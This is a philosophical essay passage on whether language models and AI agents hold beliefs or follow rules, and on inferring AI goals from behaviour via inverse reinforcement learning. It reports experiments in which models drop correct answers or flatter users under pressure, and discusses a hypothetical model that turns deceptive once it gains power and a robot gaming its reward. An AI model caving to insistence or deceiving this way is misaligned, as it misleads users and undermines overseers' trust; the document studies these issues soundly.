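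Slow changes are harder to detect. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether a Crusoe who talked to himself might gradually change how he used his words without noticing. If Robinson's word for "ripe" has slowly come to cover paler berries, looking at a berry three times today won't reveal the change, because he will follow the new use each time, and his memory of the old use may have changed too. A record would help, such as a row of coloured pebbles he laid out years ago to match the berries he then called ripe. The pebbles would not have changed along with his memory. He would still have to judge whether a berry matches them, but he could repeat that judgement as often as he liked.

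Repetition doesn't correct a constant bias. If Robinson is colour-blind and can't tell red berries from green ones, he will do no better on the hundredth look than on the first. Most people's errors are probably a mixture of biased and random ones. Suppose he still gets one berry in ten wrong, but half of his errors are random and the other half are on a kind of berry, one in twenty of the total, that he always misjudges. Looking three times then reduces his errors only to about 5.8 per cent, and no number of looks will get them below 5.

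If Friday had normal eyesight, he could expose the bias by sorting the berries differently. But any number of people with Robinson's kind of colour-blindness would agree with him. Robinson needs a check that doesn't go wrong for the same reason his eyes do, and that check need not involve another mind. He could taste the berries, or he might find a piece of red glass on the beach, through which the red berries look bright and the green ones dark.

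One might object that if Robinson's word covers whatever looks a certain way to him, he has made no mistake, and the glass has only revealed a difference that his word ignores. But he could say the same to Friday, whose word might mean something else. In both cases, Robinson is wrong only if he was trying to sort the berries by something other than how they look to him, as he would be if he were sorting them to avoid stomach ache.

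Other people do have the practical advantage that they disagree without being asked, whereas Robinson will look through the glass only by luck or because he already suspects something. Even so, disagreement may not be enough. The chemist John Dalton, who described his own colour-blindness in 1794, had lived among people with normal eyesight all his life, but thought they disagreed with him because they gave several colours the wrong names. In 1792, when he was twenty-six, he looked at a pink geranium by candlelight and it seemed red, though by day it had seemed sky-blue. He asked his friends whether they saw the change, and only his brother did.

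## Whether language models believe or follow rules on these accounts

Robinson has handled bananas all his life but has never heard anybody talk about them. A language model is almost his opposite, because it can produce pages about bananas without ever having come across one. It is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text will continue, using more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A model is therefore hardly an isolated agent, and the question for accounts that require other people is whether its training gives it the right kind of contact with them.

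### A party in Smallville

Pettit takes his account of belief from Stalnaker, for whom believing and desiring are dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies the same theory to *language agents*, programs that use a language model to decide what to do and keep written records for the model to consult. Its main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records whatever the agent observes in a "memory stream", in ordinary English, and the model picks out the important entries, draws general conclusions from them and plans the day. One agent's description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

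The argument that this agent has beliefs and desires goes roughly like this:

1. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
2. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.
3. The sentences in the agent's memory stream give it dispositions of both kinds.

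Therefore, the agent has beliefs and desires.

The sentence about the party has a better claim to be the agent's belief than a shopping list has to be a fridge's, because the agent uses the sentence in its planning and the sentence affects whom it talks to. The argument therefore depends on the records lasting and controlling what the agent does. An agent that wrote down one goal and acted on another wouldn't have the desire it had recorded. The program around the model also matters, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the models themselves, and ask separately whether their internal states represent anything and whether they have dispositions to act. Such dispositions are harder to establish for a model that only produces text.

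Interpretationists would reach the same verdict on the party planner, since it would be hard to say what its many conversations had in common without attributing to it the goal of a party. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to AI systems. Dennett tries to prevent this by attributing beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This requirement excludes thermometers but probably not the party planner. Philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel, who think belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, would call an agent without experiences at most a borderline case of a believer.

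Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable version of interpretationism predicts that language agents have beliefs, and they quote Davidson among the interpretationists. Their conclusion fits Dennett much better than Davidson, who thought that attributing beliefs to dogs and missiles could be a useful way to explain what they do and still be false. The interpreter's evidence also matters. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter starts from facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's starts from all the physical facts. Lewis's interpreter could therefore read a language agent's memory stream as well as watch it hand out invitations.

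### What a model and its user can both respond to

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer thinks if an interrogator can't tell its typed answers from a person's. Davidson objected that someone who sees only the answers can't observe what in the world causes them, and so has no evidence that the machine means anything by them. *Davidson on Turing* attributes two premises to him, that concepts consist in certain causal connections between a thinker and things, and that Turing's machine lacks these connections. It calls the reasoning "entirely fallacious" because only some concepts involve such connections. If so, the machine might still have the concept of a number, but this wouldn't give it the concept of a cow.

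Suppose Ann tells a model that there is a cow in the field, and the model warns her not to get between the cow and its calf. Ann is responding to the cow and the model is responding to Ann, so their chains of causes don't meet at the cow. The model is connected to cows indirectly, because many of the people whose writing went into its training data had seen them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for the model's words to refer. Steffen Koch argues that the names a model uses refer because they continue chains of use that run back through the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model joins these chains, but allows its names a derivative reference that depends on design intentions. The model would then be like Blackburn's two calculating machines, since its makers' intentions would help to determine what its answers are about. Søgaard (2025), in *Do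 Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five standard positions in this debate, which differ, among other things, over whether reference depends on causes inside or outside the system and whether chatbots trained on feedback have a kind of meaning that other models lack.

None of these proposals provides the triangle Davidson requires. But even a model that handles only text can form one with a user when the object they share is itself a text. If Ann pastes in a poem or a computer program, she and the model both respond to it, and each responds to what the other writes about it. So a chatbot can meet this condition for texts before it can meet it for physical things such as cows. If the model can also run the program, the result doesn't depend on what either of them thinks, since the program may crash even if Ann is sure it works.

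A model that receives images can form a triangle with Ann and a cow, though not very securely. Light from the cow causes both Ann's response and the numbers in the photograph the model receives. But Ludwig's television example applies here, because the image file is also a common cause, and the model has no other way of reaching the cow. A robot could walk round the cow and touch it, as Robinson can with his bananas. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think developers can already build language agents that act in the physical world, and cite Google's PaLM-E, which used a language model to control a robot. If common causes matter, the robot is better placed than the chatbot because it has several routes to the same thing, but it would have those routes even with no one to talk to.

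Davidson also required a history of communication, which training probably doesn't provide. The people who rate a model's answers change how it responds, but they don't usually discuss their ratings with it, so the process is more like conditioning than communication. Later conversations don't normally change the model itself, and they leave a trace only if something like a memory stream records them.

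### Admitting a mistake

According to Davidson, a believer must also have the concept of error. Models write fluently about error and apologise for their own. To test how much these apologies indicate, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions to 14 models and challenged each answer, right or wrong, with remarks like "That's completely false" or "That's baseless". Of the 32,340 replies, which another language model classified, 65 per cent kept the original claim and 85 per cent were accommodating towards the user. About a third contained an explicit apology, and 58.7 per cent of those still kept the claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of the replies without one. More strongly worded challenges produced more apologies. A model's apology is therefore only weak evidence that it has changed its answer, let alone that it has noticed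 an error.

Cases where the user makes the mistake give little more reason for confidence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively, and one of its categories of response is praise for the user's statement.

A more informative test is whether a model can act on the difference between seeming right and being right. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line treats its first attempt as having failed to fit the facts. This seems to be at least as good evidence of having the concept of belief, in Roskies's modest sense, as the monkey's search for the missing banana. Some research also suggests that models can estimate what they know. Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected the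 change. They sometimes did, but very unreliably.

A chatbot comes closer than a dog to meeting Davidson's condition about error, because it discusses its mistakes and a dog never does. The dog comes closer to meeting his condition about objects, because it chases actual cats, while the chatbot has contact with them only through words and pictures. Davidson thought neither condition could be met without the other. If language models really have the concept of error without meeting the condition about objects, that counts against him, though he would probably say that they only appear to have the concept.

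Verheggen's blackberry example suggests another test. The woman at the bush needs someone who can disagree with her. A language model could fill that role only if it kept disagreeing when it had grounds to. If it gave in whenever she insisted, she would in effect be settling the matter alone.

### Reasons and insistence

Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged also matters for Pettit, whose humanoids look for what went wrong when they disagree. Several recent experiments try to distinguish *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, from changing an answer for a reason.

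Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, and after each answer wrote: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This challenge contains no information about the question. One model, Qwen3-4B, at first answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. When it had about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones:

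- Right answers lost: 0.136 × 660 ≈ 90
- Wrong answers put right: 0.432 × 340 ≈ 147

The challenge therefore raised its score by 57 questions, or 5.7 points. When Lee allowed it only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right ones, and its score fell by 1.3 points. In general, if *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the rate of correction and *k* the rate of caving, then a challenge helps only if

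*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

For Qwen3-4B with full replies, the threshold is 0.432 / 0.568, or about 76 per cent.

The user's doubt here prompts the model to check its answer, much as an odd taste prompts someone eating a supposed tomato to check what it is. The model does seem to check when it has room in its reply, since a model that dropped every wrong answer and chose at random among the other three options would be right only a third of the time. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measures how selective a model is by dividing the rate at which it reverses wrong answers by the rate at which it reverses right ones. Counting only the reversals that ended in the right answer, Qwen3-4B's ratio is about 3.2 with long replies and 1.5 with short ones. But even with long replies, it abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers in which it had been at least 90 per cent confident. Lee's models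 were also much smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a neutral "Are you sure?" changed between 4 and 11 per cent of answers, while false counter-claims changed between 15 and 34 per cent. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of pressure from a user and of evidence on four open models. When a model had answered correctly, they told it they thought a wrong answer was right and asked whether it was sure. When a model had answered wrongly, they gave it a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The table shows how often the models gave way or corrected themselves, averaged over four sets of questions.

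| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

On Pettit's account, another person's judgement is evidence, so it would be reasonable for a model to sometimes change its answer when someone disagrees, and odd if it never did. It may also be sensible for a model to trust a reference work more than a user, just as Pettit's humanoids discount a witness who couldn't see the animal properly. But a note that explains why an answer is right should count about the same whoever passes it on.

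Ma and colleagues also found that training a model to resist pressure could make it less responsive to evidence. After they trained Llama-3.1 to keep its right answers under pressure, it gave way 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions, but it also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. The parts of the network behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially. Lee found a similar connection when replies were cut short. A signal that predicted when a model would correct a wrong answer also predicted when it would drop a right one, beyond what the model's confidence already showed. With full replies, the signal added nothing. So whether a model distinguishes reasons from insistence may depend on how much it can write before it answers.

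Larger models do worse when the user's claim is harder to check. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 short conversations about contested questions of value, in which the user insisted on a view without giving a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent of a subset of 100. Independent coders judged that 18.4 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's were principled, meaning that the model was responding to new evidence, an argument or an overlooked value. They classed 49.1 per cent of Claude's revisions and 62.3 per cent of GPT-4o's as capitulation. The paper describes its capitulation figures as lower bounds, but the coders were told to choose capitulation when unsure, which would raise the figures. Both models did best where the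 user's claim was factual and could be checked.

In Pettit's story, teachers and pupils care about being right because they have to find the same animal. The people who rate a model's answers share no such task with it, and according to research that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, they sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection. This is a reason to suspect that models defer partly for the sake of social ease. An experimenter could test this with a method based on Pettit's example of the woman who gave way to eleven companions. After a model had given way, the experimenter could tell it that the user had been looking at a different question, and see whether it went back to its first answer for that reason. The experiments by Lee, Ma, Alnasser and Vishwarupe all stop after one challenge, so they don't test this.

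On present evidence, models do part of what Pettit requires. They can recheck an answer and often find the mistake, but they also give in to insistence when they shouldn't. They lack the next step, which is learning when to distrust their own judgment, as the man who bought the navy coat learns to distrust the shop's lighting. A chatbot that keeps nothing from its conversations can't carry such a lesson from one to the next, although a language agent could write a warning in its memory stream.

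### Understanding as a position in a practice

Better scores on such tests would not change Fenoglio's conclusion in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that all the normative activity in a conversation with a language model happens on the human side. On his account, only the person receiving an output enforces correctness, only people are accountable for it, and what the output counts as depends entirely on how people take it up. Following Brandom, he holds that to make a claim is to take on a commitment for which others can challenge or sanction the speaker. Whether a system does this depends on its position in a practice, and Fenoglio writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion."

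Understanding doesn't seem to depend on social standing in the way that being a judge depends on holding an office. If everyone in a village refused to treat a woman's remarks as claims, she would lose her standing in their conversations, but she would still understand what they said about her. The view that understanding requires such standing isn't absurd, though. Reasoning like a judge doesn't make someone a judge, and when a model gives bad advice, we hold the people who built or used it responsible.

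Fenoglio argues in his defence that the rule-following arguments establish that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. That is Kripke's sceptical conclusion, and as Blackburn and Wright pointed out, the sceptic's argument applies to communities as well. A model that answers questions all day is also not isolated in the relevant way, since people challenge its answers and it can challenge theirs. Fenoglio would reply that the model only seems to challenge them, because whatever it does belongs to the level of causes. But then his verdict comes from his theory of norms, and nothing about language models supports it. He leaves open whether a future system in some new institutional arrangement could have the standing he thinks present ones lack.

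Kripke's Wittgenstein, who also appeals to a community, seems to give the opposite verdict. A model that answers 125 to 68 + 57, and keeps giving the answers its users would give, passes his test for meaning addition more easily than most schoolchildren. But his account relies on how people actually talk, and they talk about machines in different ways. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats the answer as relative to a framework.

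### Signals that agents develop for themselves

Language models get their words from people, so it is hard to tell which of their abilities come from interaction and which from imitation. Other researchers start with agents that have no words and train them together. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave two agents a task in which each could see only its own state but needed to know its partner's. The agents could send each other any of seven tokens during ten-step episodes, and only success at the task shaped how they used the tokens. They learned to send messages that mainly carried information about the sender's own state. Each agent also received an echo of what it had sent, and learned to detect when the echo differed from the token it had meant to send.

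Wu and Xiao expected the first result, since the agents could hardly do the task otherwise, but they consider the detection of mismatches a discovery. Because they had supplied the echo themselves, they designed controls to find out what the agents had learned. In one, the echo came from a different episode. In another, both agents' tokens arrived in random order, with no label showing which agent had produced each one.

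An agent that can notice when its signal has gone wrong seems to have a standard for its own behaviour, which is more than a pigeon needs. But the standard covers only transmission. If the agent sends the token it normally uses for a different state, and the echo returns that token unchanged, the agent detects no mistake, although it has misinformed its partner. It is like a humanoid who notices that she has mispronounced "tigroo" but has no idea that the animal might be a boar. One of the controls comes closer to a standard of truth, because the sender's state could change after the sender had reported it. An agent that then sent a new token would be replacing a message that was no longer true, but it could do this simply by reporting its present state again.

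The tokens may still have content, as the frog's brain state does. Training kept whatever helped the agents succeed together, so a token's function is to inform the partner of the sender's state, and a token sent in the wrong state is a misrepresentation. A signal can't have this function without a partner to inform. This supports a constitutive claim about signals of this kind, but not about belief, because the agents' responses to their own states don't depend on a partner in the same way.

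Whether the agents have a rule also depends on how they handle new cases. A code for a few fixed states could be a short list of associations. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) describes earlier work on when trained agents' codes become compositional, so that the agents can combine parts of old messages to express new meanings. Combining parts in this way would show that the agents are sensitized to a pattern, but Pettit thinks following a rule takes more than sensitization. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules from agents' messages, and notes that little research has been done on what such messages mean. The messages accord with the extracted rules, but more evidence would be needed to show that the agents were trying to conform to them.

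Simulations of *naming games* have shown since the 1990s that groups of agents can also converge on a shared vocabulary with nobody in charge. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), experimenters instead introduce made-up words, and the agents must learn from examples what the words apply to and come to share them. An agent can then apply a word wrongly, but the experimenters set the standard. To show interactive rule-following, an agent that disagreed with the others would have to check whether something had misled it or them, and sometimes keep its own answer. Agents that merely changed their words until they matched would be conforming as Haugeland's nutcrackers do.

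### One agent, several verdicts

The accounts disagree even about a system as simple as Smallville's party planner:

| Account | What decides the matter | Beliefs | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker, Dennett | Whether its records and behaviour fit together as those of a rational agent | Yes | Not settled by having beliefs |
| Kripke's Wittgenstein | Whether people would accept its answers as agreeing with theirs | People may say so | People may say so |
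| Davidson | Shared objects, a history of communication and the concept of error | Doubtful | Not needed for speech |
| Pettit | Whether it treats disagreement as a sign of a mistake | Yes | Not yet shown |
| Fenoglio | Whether it can be held to account in a shared practice | Outside its reach | No |
| Blackburn, Azzouni | Whether it corrects its answers when they lead it astray | Possible | Possible without company |

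A robot body might change Davidson's verdict but shouldn't affect Pettit's, since a robot that gave way to anyone who insisted would be no closer to following a rule. Davidson's verdict is also the hardest to state for Smallville. Two of its inhabitants can respond to the same simulated café and to what the other says about it, so they seem to form a triangle. The café is not a physical place, but the descriptions and the program that make it up are a real common cause of what both agents do. Even if that is enough for a triangle, the words the agents use about the café already had meanings before they met, because the model learned them from people.

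## What observation can show about an AI system's goals

The party planner in Smallville got its goal of holding a party from a written description, which anyone could read. Most AI systems have no such description, or none that reliably controls what they do, so their developers often have to infer goals from behaviour. Observation here means watching what a system does without choosing the situations it encounters.

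A system's *policy* is what it does in each situation it can meet. Its *reward function* expresses its goal by giving each outcome a number that represents its value to the system. Anyone who knows the reward function, and knows that the system plans well, can work out the policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does the reverse, inferring a reward function from behaviour. Researchers developed it largely so that machines could learn what people want by watching them, but the same mathematics applies when people watch machines.

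### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a corridor of five cells. It starts each run in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at a time. The delivery point and the charger are both in cell 5, where the run ends. An observer wonders whether the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the delivery point or a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. To make earlier rewards better than later ones, let each step of delay reduce a reward to 0.9 of its value:

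- If the robot goes straight to cell 5, the reward comes on the second step and is worth 0.9.
- If it steps left first and then goes to cell 5, the reward comes on the fourth step and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Going straight is best under either hypothesis, by the same margin, so a thousand runs support "deliver" and "reach the charger" equally. They also support "get as far right as possible".

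This is true only while the corridor stays as it is. If a cleaner happened to push the charger into cell 1, the observer would learn a good deal from the next run, although she hadn't arranged the change. Astronomers can't move the planets, yet they have learned a great deal by waiting for them to line up. But someone who only watches depends on luck and may not know what to wait for.

The two hypotheses about the robot resemble plus and quus, which agree on every sum Jones has done. One difference is that nobody seriously believes Jones meant quus, whereas "reach the charger" is as natural a goal for a robot as "deliver". A more important difference is that Kripke's sceptic thinks Jones's meaning would remain open even if we knew everything about her, while the observer in the corridor only lacks information. The robot is already disposed to go one way or the other if the charger is in cell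 1, and its internal states give it this disposition. An engineer who opened it up might find that its program looks up the charger's position and never the delivery point's. This check would not rule out quus-like goals, such as delivering until the corridor is longer than any building. The engineer can say about those goals only what Blackburn says about Jones.

The robot's training history may help less than its internal states. If the developers rewarded it whenever it reached cell 5, and the charger was always there, the training favoured both goals equally. The developers' intention that it make deliveries doesn't settle the matter either. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply to machines Wittgenstein's point that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. They compare a machine that finds an unwelcome way to reach its goal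 with the American football players who invented the flying wedge, in which a whole team linked arms and charged down the field. No rule forbade this until the game's authorities saw its effect on the game and banned it. A robot rewarded each time it arrived with a parcel might likewise carry one parcel in and out of cell 5 all day.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Someone who knew the best policy for every cell would still not know the reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best route as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change that also makes no difference. Give each cell any number at all as its *potential*, except that the final cell has potential 0. Then pay the robot for each move as follows:

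added payment = 0.9 × (potential of the cell it enters) − (potential of the cell it leaves)

Suppose each cell's potential is minus its distance from cell 5, so that cell 4 has −1, cell 3 has −2 and cell 2 has −3. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 earns an extra 1, for a total of 2 with the original reward.

| Route | Worth, with a reward only for arriving | Worth, with the added payments |
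|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.729 | 2.729 |

Every route from cell 3 to cell 5 gains exactly 2, because the potentials of the cells in between cancel out. One robot is rewarded for each step towards cell 5 and the other only for arriving, but they always take the same route. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

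An observer usually knows more about the environment, and then further changes to the reward become possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies every change that leaves the best policies for a known environment the same, assuming finitely many states and an observer with unlimited data. Such an observer learns which moves are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. The robot might lose a tenth of a point or a million points by stepping left from cell 3, but since it never steps left, its behaviour is the same in both cases.

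An observer who sees only actual runs learns less still, because the robot doesn't visit cells it has no reason to visit. Suppose reaching cell 1 would also end the run and be worth *x* to the robot. Cells 1 and 5 are both two steps from cell 3, so the robot will always go right if *x* is less than 1. A thousand identical runs would show only that *x* is less than 1.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goals than one that always chooses the best action. Suppose it errs at random, and more often when an error loses it less reward. The frequency of each error then shows how much reward the agent loses by making it. Skalse and colleagues proved that an observer who knows how error-prone such an agent is can recover its rewards almost completely for the situations it can reach. The observer still cannot determine potentials, or how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes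 of a single action when chance decides between them.

This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who wants to build a second robot for the same corridor, since every reward function that fits the observations leads to the same moves. But it can matter a great deal if the environment changes. On a dry floor, moving right from cell 3 never leaves the robot in cell 2, so the observer learns nothing about what that outcome is worth. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot sometimes slides backwards, the reward function she inferred may give sliding any value, even an absurd one. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Developers face the same difficulty when they watch an AI system in a trial and then release it into different conditions.

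### Pursuing a goal, or failing to avoid it

These results assume that the agent plans well or errs in a known way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function *R* and its *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. They assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so she can predict everything it does. She only has to work out which part of the policy comes from *R* and which from *p*.

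She can't do this from the policy alone. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

A robot that has a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 and always takes the best route would behave the same in every corridor as an anti-rational robot that has a reward of −1 for reaching cell 5 and always takes the worst route. The anti-rational robot goes straight to cell 5 because the straight route is worth −0.9 to it and the detour −0.729. Watching what the robots do after a cleaner moves the charger therefore wouldn't help an observer tell them apart.

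The anti-rational robot is hardly a more complicated hypothesis than the sensible one by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, because turning a sensible description into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function.

Some much less plausible descriptions of the agent are about as simple as any that fit its behavior. In one, every outcome has zero reward, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. In another, the agent gets a reward for each move that belongs to its policy, and its planner always takes the move with the highest immediate reward. Both are only slightly longer than a description of the policy itself. No correct description can be much shorter, because any planner and reward function that fit must together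 yield the policy.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the description people would find reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones, because human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such facts. A parcel robot may have no such biases, and then its sensible description might be as short as any, but it would still have an opposite of about the same length.

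To infer an AI system's goals from its behavior, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. She can't learn these by watching. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so presumably they already share such assumptions.

Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this sort. It counts against the anti-rational description, because it makes no sense for a robot averse to cell 5 to always go there. But Armstrong and Mindermann treat such an assumption as a way to choose between two agents that might both exist. Davidson thought that a creature that couldn't be interpreted as largely rational wouldn't have beliefs and desires, so on his view there would be no anti-rational agent to exclude.

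Stalnaker treats desires as dispositions to act, which supports Davidson on this. On this account, a robot that takes the quickest route to cell 5 from everywhere desires to be there, whether an engineer writes the number as positive or negative. Engineers often write goals as quantities to minimise, and nobody concludes that their machines want to maximise those quantities and are failing.

Charity is less useful when the agent is only somewhat irrational. Suppose a robot visits cell 2 on every run before it goes to cell 5. It may want something in cell 2, or it may plan badly. Both explanations treat it as largely rational, so charity does little to decide between them. When we interpret people, we can draw on what we know about human wants and weaknesses, but developers know much less about the weaknesses of a new AI system, which may not resemble human ones.

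How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the robot's goal. Someone who has the robot's whole policy and only wants to predict its behavior doesn't need to know the goal. Someone who wants to help the robot get what it wants does, because helping the anti-rational robot would mean keeping it away from cell 5. Developers who worry about what a system will do also want predictions, but they have never seen its whole policy, so they attribute goals to it to extend what they have seen to new situations.

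### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One measure they criticise comes from MacDermott and colleagues (2024). It scores a system as more directed towards a goal the better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal as well as possible. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

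Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse in a maze without cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one just wandering. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement again looks the same as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals that a system can't affect, but whether this excludes the black hole depends on how one describes the case.

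These examples show that some mazes are bad places to find out what a mouse wants, just as the corridor is a bad place to find out about the robot. They don't show that the mouse or the robot has no goals. A woman in an empty kitchen may prefer cheese to olives even though nothing she does there shows it.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal goes deeper. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Would it go after cream cheese? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? The first question has an answer, since the mouse would either run after cream cheese or not, but the second has none, because nothing a mouse does could bear on it. Like the dog's belief about the oak, a mouse's goal may be coarser than our descriptions of it. Behavior can distinguish "deliver" from "reach the charger", since they lead to opposite moves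 once the charger is in cell 1.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of using a *probe*, a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal states. Different networks may pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe may not find a common sign of it. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave a probe the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They admit that the kind of probe might be at fault, although two kinds gave the same result. Running each network on examples of both tasks would presumably have shown which it had learned, so the experiment casts doubt on this use of probes but doesn't show that there is no fact about what a network has learned.

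They add that a goal may depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse can be looking for cheese even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow. Davidson, as an externalist, would agree. But a researcher can study a mouse's surroundings as well as its brain.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the calculations soon become unmanageable when there are several agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the other mouse expects it to do. This is a serious practical problem, but Rajcic and Søgaard also write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

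Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system, and that several models may be equally valid if each predicts successfully. Suppose two models attribute different goals to the robot. If they predict different moves in some situation, what the robot would do there favours one of them, whoever is watching. If they agree about every situation, they may differ only in a choice of sign. Either way, a developer who asks whether the robot would abandon a parcel to reach its charger is asking about the robot, not herself. The practical disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests, because Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They recommend simulating agents in realistic surroundings, which requires researchers to choose the situations.

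### Rules with an expiry date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a more alarming conclusion from underdetermination. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, calls the alignment of AI with human values "a fool's errand". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations.
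2. Whatever developers learn from tests, or from a model's internal workings, comes from a tiny part of these situations.
3. For any good rule that fits this evidence, infinitely many bad rules fit it equally well.
4. If bad rules fit the evidence equally well, developers can't reliably tell that a model has learned the good one.

Therefore, nobody can reliably align a language model.

He compares a model that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lies after that. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but that doesn't refute the argument, since the example works just as well with a later date.

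The last premise causes the trouble. Infinitely many rules also fit everything we know about steel, and under some of them it loses its strength next Tuesday. Engineers still build bridges because their theory of why steel is strong gives them no reason to expect a change on Tuesday. Blackburn made a similar point about the "shmittle" glass. Scientists never eliminate every rival hypothesis. They look for evidence against the rivals they have some reason to take seriously, and stay ready to change their minds. If the existence of other rules that fit the evidence made reliable belief impossible, we could not have reliable beliefs about steel, medicines or our friends either.

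The same objection applies to Arvan's remedy. He thinks we can get AI to behave well only the way we get people to, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But deterrence works only if its target keeps responding to penalties as before, and we have only finite evidence that it will.

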